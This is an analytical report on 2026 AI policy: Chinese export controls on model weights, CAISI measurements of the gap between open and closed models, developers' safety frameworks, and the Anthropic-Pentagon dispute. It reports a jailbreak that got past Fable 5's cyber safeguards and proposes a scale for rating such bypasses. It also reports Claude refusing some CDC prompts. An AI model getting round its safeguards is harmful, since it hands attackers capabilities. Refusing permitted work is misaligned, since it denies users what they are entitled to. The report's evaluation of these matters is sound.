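China's export controls on AI are newer. In July, Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of AI systems for generating malicious code above certain thresholds and require an export licence for AI-assisted vulnerability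 discovery, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The draft would also require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that meets any of three tests: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to meet the first test in October, while four met the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The third test is much vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and a model could qualify on a single measure, such as how many people use it.

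Suppose a German carmaker wants to use a new Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters. The ministry's explanation, as reported for the state news agency Xinhua by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, would give these results:

| How the carmaker gets the model | Export licence under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's API or app | Not needed |
| On the developer's own cloud servers in Germany | Needed, but can be automatic |
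| As a private copy on the carmaker's servers | Needed |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not needed |

Publishing a restricted model's weights for the first time would also qualify for an automatic licence. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

China's draft would control the transfer of weights but not API use. The US Commerce Department's June order covered hosted access too, requiring licences even for people who would never receive any weights. China's approach is closer to the ordinary meaning of an export, and it suits Chinese companies that want to sell API access abroad.

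The proposal was still a draft in early December, but developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week. So far, the new system has delayed these two companies very little.

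### Open weights after release

On 16 June, four days after the US order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. The complete model takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model requires much more expensive equipment.

The EU could order Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.2, and China could require a licence for the next version, but neither step would delete existing copies. The Commission could have a strong legal case against the largest Chinese models, which probably exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. ChinaTalk estimates that training them took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations.

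Withholding an American model can keep a capability scarce only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. Estimates of how long that will take depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### Measuring the gap

The US testing centre CAISI has published the most detailed estimates. It compares models using a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits these values to many results, then looks for the date when the best US models had the same ability as the Chinese model.

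In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On this scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI works for a government that wants to show an American lead. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it included unpublished tasks that developers were unlikely to have trained on.

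Two later assessments are CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the American centre wrote with the UK AI Security Institute. Both appeared in July, although officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports.

| Model | Overall gap | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April | About 8 months | 32% on hard hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
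| GLM-5.2, released in June | About 6 months (similar to GPT-5.2) | About 4 months behind (similar to Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Kimi K3, released in July | Not estimated | 32% on a test of writing exploits, against 24% for GLM-5.2 |

The UK institute separately estimated that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Some press reports made the gap look smaller. Asokan (2026), in *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs. Finding bugs is only part of an attack, so GLM-5.2 could still be far behind at exploiting them.

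### How long withholding a model works

Going by these figures, withholding a US model keeps its capabilities out of open-weight models for roughly four to eight months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so on that estimate open models would match it between August and December. Kimi K3 had not matched it in July. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained the ability to run any code it chose, the most serious outcome. The strongest US models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights.

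This estimate could be too short. CAISI compares publicly available models, which competitors can distil by training their own models on the answers. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer Zvi says he believes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude, probably including Fable. Competitors cannot easily distil a model they cannot use, so a fully withheld model might keep its lead longer than a public one would.

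Other American companies can end the scarcity much sooner. By late June, OpenAI had a model that it said was competitive with Mythos Preview on one cyber benchmark. OpenAI's customers got that capability with safeguards, whereas people who download an open model can remove its safeguards.

A brief suspension achieves much less. Suspending Fable 5 for 19 days could delay an attacker or a competitor by about 19 days at most, and Anthropic had already sold access for three days. The delay could still be useful if defenders used it to repair a particular flaw, but it could do little to preserve an American lead.

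### What the measurements cannot show

A gap in months is an average over tests, but an attacker may need only one skill. The evidence on cyber capability is limited. CAISI estimated part of DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the challenges. For Kimi K3, the two institutes based their overall cyber estimate on only the 41 exploit tasks, which all involve the same browser engine, so the margin of error is wide.

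They also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed all 32 steps in one of the attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models averaged step 28.5. But the network had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attack, and the testers gave the model its initial access. A real company might be harder to attack, although some are poorly defended.

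The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help with an attack than those scores suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting an attack. For a criminal without special access, the gap between the US models and Kimi K3 may therefore be smaller than the measured gap.

A model months behind the frontier can also do harm. CrowdStrike researchers reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Benchmarks cannot show how many of those attacks would have succeeded without the model, and they do not measure the benefit to defenders. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that defenders can run a downloaded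 model on logs and vulnerability reports that must not leave their own systems.

### Chinese developers begin to hold back

Estimates based on past releases assume that Chinese developers will keep publishing the weights of their best models, but by November that was less certain. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release. Removing attack techniques from the training data makes misuse harder, but someone with the weights can try to train the model on those techniques.

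On 3 December DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its future models. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes three levels of scrutiny, which become stricter as a model's abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biological threats approach those of the most advanced systems. DeepSeek will approve hosted access and downloads separately. Before publishing weights, it plans to test the model as a downloader would run it, without the protections of its online service.

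The policy does not commit DeepSeek to closing any particular model. Its levels depend on how a model compares with the best available, so a model that DeepSeek considers too dangerous to publish today could qualify for publication later because competitors have built better ones, even if it is no safer.

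## What a published safety commitment does in dealings with government

DeepSeek's December policy is a safety framework, a public document in which a developer says which capabilities call for which safeguards before training or release. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but governments have found uses for them. A state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, an official can quote the company's warnings against it, and a department can accept new promises as a reason to lift a restriction. The company can also rewrite its framework, sometimes before it has had to give anything up to keep its promises.

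### How a framework becomes enforceable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers and protection of unreleased weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so the state is enforcing the company's own standard.

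Only California's attorney general can sue to enforce SB 53. The act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.0025% for one that takes in $40 billion.

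Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model above a certain threshold before release, but then skips the test because a competitor is about to launch. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the broken promise, and more if the developer had falsely claimed that the test took place. But the developer could have changed its framework first to make outside testing optional. It would have had 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so the public might have learned of the change only after the release. A developer that had promised only to consider outside testing could have skipped the test without breaking its promise. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

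Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in December 2025 it wrote that the law would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". The word is accurate, because companies can still abandon their commitments under the law but must do so publicly. In the same post, Anthropic split its own commitments between the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, and its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which remains voluntary.

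One part of SB 53 may also apply to the voluntary policy. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule is not limited to the compliance framework, so a company that falsely claimed to be following a voluntary pledge could break the law even though the pledge was not binding.

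SB 53 would have been little help to Anthropic in the June dispute. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Attacks by human hackers who use a model to find software flaws mostly fall outside that definition. The act does not let California approve or block a release, and federal law overrides it, so complying with it could not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department.

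New York and the EU have also built on the companies' frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to write and follow a safety and security framework. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches those duties. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the fine could be more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

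### Warnings and caveats as evidence

In June, David Sacks said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks said this got everyone very worried, but allowed that there was some truth in it. O'Brien reports the remark as an example of Trump's allies blaming Anthropic for the government's closer scrutiny of AI.

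"Cyber weapon" may be Sacks's phrase and not Amodei's, since Sacks was summarising. Anthropic made a similar point in milder language in its launch post of 9 June, writing that Mythos-class models had reached a threshold where they "present significant risks".

That warning made the Amazon report more alarming. By Anthropic's own account, only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking skills from the public. An official who believed the warning could take any report of a bypass to mean that the public now had those skills. But that depended on how much the bypass unlocked, and he could not learn that from the warning.

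A company that wants to say less about danger has limited room to do so under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the company had said that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it was below OpenAI's own risk threshold. Officials may give little weight to a threshold that a company both writes and applies, or they may have wanted to examine any model with strong cyber skills after Mythos.

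Anthropic's earlier caveats helped its defence. On 10 June, two days before the order, SecurityBrief Asia reported Anthropic's statement that no system was likely to prevent all universal jailbreaks indefinitely. The company had also said that outside researchers competing for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The report confirms Anthropic's later claim that it had admitted the limits of its safeguards before the order.

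The caveat is a good answer to any suggestion that Anthropic had misled people about its safeguards, but a weaker one to the charge that the release was unwise, because an official could take it as an admission that Anthropic sold the model knowing someone would get past its protections.

Sacks said the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The caveat also exposed a difficulty with this demand, because even if Anthropic blocked one technique, it could not promise that nobody would find another.

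### Scoring the Amazon bypass

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale based on its four proposed criteria. Assessors rate a jailbreak on each criterion, and the total sets its level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

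The table applies the draft to the Amazon report, using the facts Anthropic gave on 30 June and in its first statement. The ratings are illustrative, not official.

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models produced the same results |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Above zero, because it revealed several flaws |
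| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Unclear, since the model produced demonstration code for only one flaw |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Probably high, because the request resembled ordinary defensive work |

The zero in the first row makes the whole result CJS-0. Anthropic based its claim on tests of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

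Under this approach, a jailbreak can become less serious without any change in the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

The government could object that these tests measure only what Amazon's researchers happened to find. If weaker models can find the same flaws, the published examples gave attackers nothing new, but the technique might still extract something more dangerous on the next attempt. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to check. The draft partly allows for this worry by letting assessors set a level above the calculated score but never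 below it.

In the same document, Anthropic puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5's classifiers should block. One of Amazon's results was code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, yet Anthropic described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work. That description may be fair, because security testers do write such code to prove that a flaw is real. But an official could reasonably say that the safeguards had let through something they were supposed to stop, even if it did little harm.

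Anthropic also has an interest in the scale. It drafted the scale after losing its product over a jailbreak, which the scale would put at the lowest level. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's involvement makes the draft more credible, although all three sell Anthropic's models. Anthropic's view of the jailbreak itself has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order.

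CAISI's opinion should carry more weight than any company's. According to Anthropic, CAISI praised both the original and the improved safeguards. If so, it is hard to see why CAISI's parent department needed to restrict Fable 5 so completely. But the export-control bureau also cited CAISI when defending the order, and the public has no CAISI report to check either account against.

Even an agreed scale would not settle when a government should restrict a model, because the draft does not propose a level for doing so. Officials could accept a score of CJS-1 and still issue an order. For its own response, Anthropic says it would begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

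### The undertakings of 30 June

On the day the order ended, Anthropic published four undertakings to the government.

| Undertaking | What Anthropic promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Early government access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers | How early, and for how long |
| Information sharing | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, new safeguards for independent testing, and threat reports before publication | What counts as significant |
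| Joint research | Dedicated staff, safety expertise and computing power for government work | How many people and how much computing power |
| A common industry standard | Work with government and competitors on shared, voluntary security and testing standards | What the standard would require |

Anthropic presented these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The concession was therefore smaller than it looks from the list, although the promised dedicated staff and computing power could be expensive.

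Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letters show that commitments were part of the settlement. When he partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, he noted that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, as quoted by Axios. The three commitments in his 30 June letter don't exactly match Anthropic's list, and Anthropic's promises of research staff and computing power have no obvious counterpart among them.

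The commitments' influence on the decision is harder to judge. Anthropic had also trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique, and its staff had spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials. Any of the three could have persuaded Lutnick, or simply given him a reason to end an unpopular order.

The commitments in Lutnick's letter expose Anthropic to a much heavier penalty than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, California's attorney general must go to court to penalize Anthropic for breaking its compliance framework, and can recover at most $1 million per violation. Lutnick can try to restrict Anthropic's best models again by letter if he decides that it has broken its June commitments. He has plenty of room to decide that, because the commitments use loose terms such as "significant" and "early". Anthropic could challenge him in court, but it would probably lose access to foreign customers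 in the meantime.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has been freer to change its public promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause. It removed this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

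Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to competition. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse but made stronger security against theft by governments a recommendation to the industry.

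The new policy still promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It makes no promise to delay if some competitors are close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

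The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded. Williams and Freund write that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second extended this exception to cases where competitors were about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they would rather the company state its limits honestly than make a promise it would not keep.

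They also see drawbacks. A pause would have been a convincing signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends the release will attract less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker promise but not Anthropic's additions, which include a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic still evaluates most of this work itself.

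The policy has changed often since then. Anthropic (2026) lists three more versions by the end of May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Some changes added oversight, such as Version 3.2, which let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which is not a commitment others can rely on.

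Version 3.0 also has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April and the government to restrict two models in June. Anthropic's summaries of the next three versions don't mention adding one. The company's compliance framework does cover cyber offence, but it is less well known than the safety policy. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a valuable product, only weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, so the text of a policy can be a poor guide to what a company will do.

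### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Such a model must have strong safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

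In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The threshold therefore affected how OpenAI released the model but didn't stop the release. OpenAI applied an unwelcome label to its flagship model, which is evidence against the idea that companies always find a way to stay below their thresholds. But OpenAI also judged whether its safeguards were good enough, and a company that has built an expensive model has a strong reason to decide that they are.

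### Do commitments earn trust or invite control?

The June case lends limited support to advocates' argument that published commitments give a government a reason to trust a developer. Years of frameworks, testing and public caveats did not stop the Commerce Department from issuing the June order. Commitments had more influence once Anthropic made them directly to the department, they addressed the department's concerns, and Lutnick could punish a breach.

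Sacks's remark and the growth in official concern after Anthropic's warnings support the opposite argument, that a company invites control by advertising danger. But the government would probably have learned what Mythos could do anyway, because the National Security Agency was using it. OpenAI had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 even though it described the model more reassuringly. The cases can't show how much Anthropic's warnings contributed to its harsher treatment, because it also differed from OpenAI in its alleged refusal to withdraw Fable 5 and its existing conflict with the Pentagon.

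The claim that companies drop commitments when keeping them would hurt their business has better support, at least for promises that nobody else can enforce. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge because it feared that keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage while competitors went ahead. SB 53 makes dropping such a promise more visible but hardly more expensive. However, harm to the business alone does not predict which promises a company will drop. In the same week that Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, it kept its limits on military use and lost federal business as a result.

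## The dispute over limits on military use

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted more freedom to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, than Anthropic's usage policy allowed. In most of the year's other disputes, the government wanted fewer people to use a model. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

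### The two excluded uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

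Anthropic had a different reason for each exclusion. It thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records, far too many for its staff to read, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person. On weapons, it objected that Claude was not reliable enough when a mistake could kill. Better models could remove that objection, but the one about surveillance would remain until the law changed.

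Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once the department had deployed a Claude Gov model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to department-wide policy.

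Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft terms by email from December to early March. Their private messages were polite, according to Lin, but both sides argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

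Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were in tension, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second that the government needed its product.

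Amodei refused the department's request in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Defense Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

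Hegseth did not make the formal determination until 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation bars

Hegseth used two laws that let the department exclude a supplier it considers a risk to its computer systems. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that hostile parties could plant malicious code in military networks. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

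A difference between the two definitions of risk later decided the court cases. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may do similar things to information technology or "otherwise manipulate" it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

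On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September. He also barred contractors from using those products in their work for the department.

Suppose an engine maker uses Claude to write maintenance software for Air Force jets and to answer emails from airlines. Hegseth's post would have forbidden both uses, because it banned all dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation covers only the Air Force work. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the wider ban, although Hegseth had not withdrawn it by late August.

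Trump's instruction applied to civilian agencies that the designation did not cover. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others began cutting off Claude within days. The California court has since ruled against most of them. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the surviving designation does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

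The measures also worried customers with no military work. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about the consequences of doing business with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that all the restrictions together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but it never faced all of them for long. In November it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

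### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. It filed one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under the 2018 act go directly there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It challenged everything else in federal district court in San Francisco.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | What followed |
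|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Blocks Trump's instruction, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation for the time being | The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation while it hears the case | The court heard argument in May |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Rules for Anthropic on most claims and finds the section 3252 designation unlawful | Still in effect on 25 September; the government was expected to appeal |
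| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation, 2–1 | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October; the government opposed it on 18 November |

When the judges refused in April to block the designation, they weighed the financial harm to Anthropic against the risk of interfering with military purchasing in wartime, and agreed that the case needed a quick decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). They did not rule on whether the designation was lawful.

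In the California case, Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why they would not work, but his letters to congressional committees contained no such discussion.

Lin's constitutional ruling on procedure depended on a factual mistake in Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation. Michael warned in it that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could not do this, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the error if the department had given it notice and a chance to reply.

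The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. But each new model completely replaces the previous one, and the department tests and approves it before using it. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read section 4713 much more broadly. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as "manipulating" the product even if the motive is good, because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On this reading, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train a future Claude to refuse work that the department considered part of the contract.

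The majority had some evidence of unwanted refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court relied on past refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them.

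The ruling has a wide reach because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That slightly overstates the ruling's reach, since the secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority treated the department's procedural failings as harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If courts excuse such failings that easily, the requirements will do little to protect other suppliers.

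Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. According to the case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), she said that Anthropic did meet the definition, but this appears to be an error in the summary.

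The two rulings can coexist because they apply different definitions, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. The department needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its contracts. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that an appeals court had confirmed it.

The full D.C. Circuit may still disagree. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the request for a rehearing was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

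### Was it retaliation?

The two courts also disagreed on the First Amendment. Lin found that the government had violated it by punishing Anthropic for its speech, but the D.C. Circuit majority rejected the same claim against the section 4713 designation.

The government's own words are the best evidence of retaliation. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had accepted the usage limits for two years, and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance during that time, before anyone described the company as a supply-chain risk.

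The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without losing contracts, and the department acted only after he rejected its terms. The order of events supports this argument more than Lin allowed. She stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, but Hegseth had threatened it two days before that statement and tied the threat to the contract terms. However, the threat followed weeks of press coverage of the dispute, so the timing does not show whether the government was punishing Anthropic for rejecting the terms or for speaking publicly.

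The breadth of the February measures is harder to explain without retaliation. A dispute over autonomous weapons is no reason for the Federal Housing Finance Agency to drop a chatbot, or for the Pentagon to stop an engine maker from using one to answer airline emails. The narrower ban on using Claude in defence work fits the contract dispute much better. The evidence therefore supports Lin's finding more strongly for the president's instruction and Hegseth's post than for the designation that survived.

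### OpenAI's agreement and the government's standard terms

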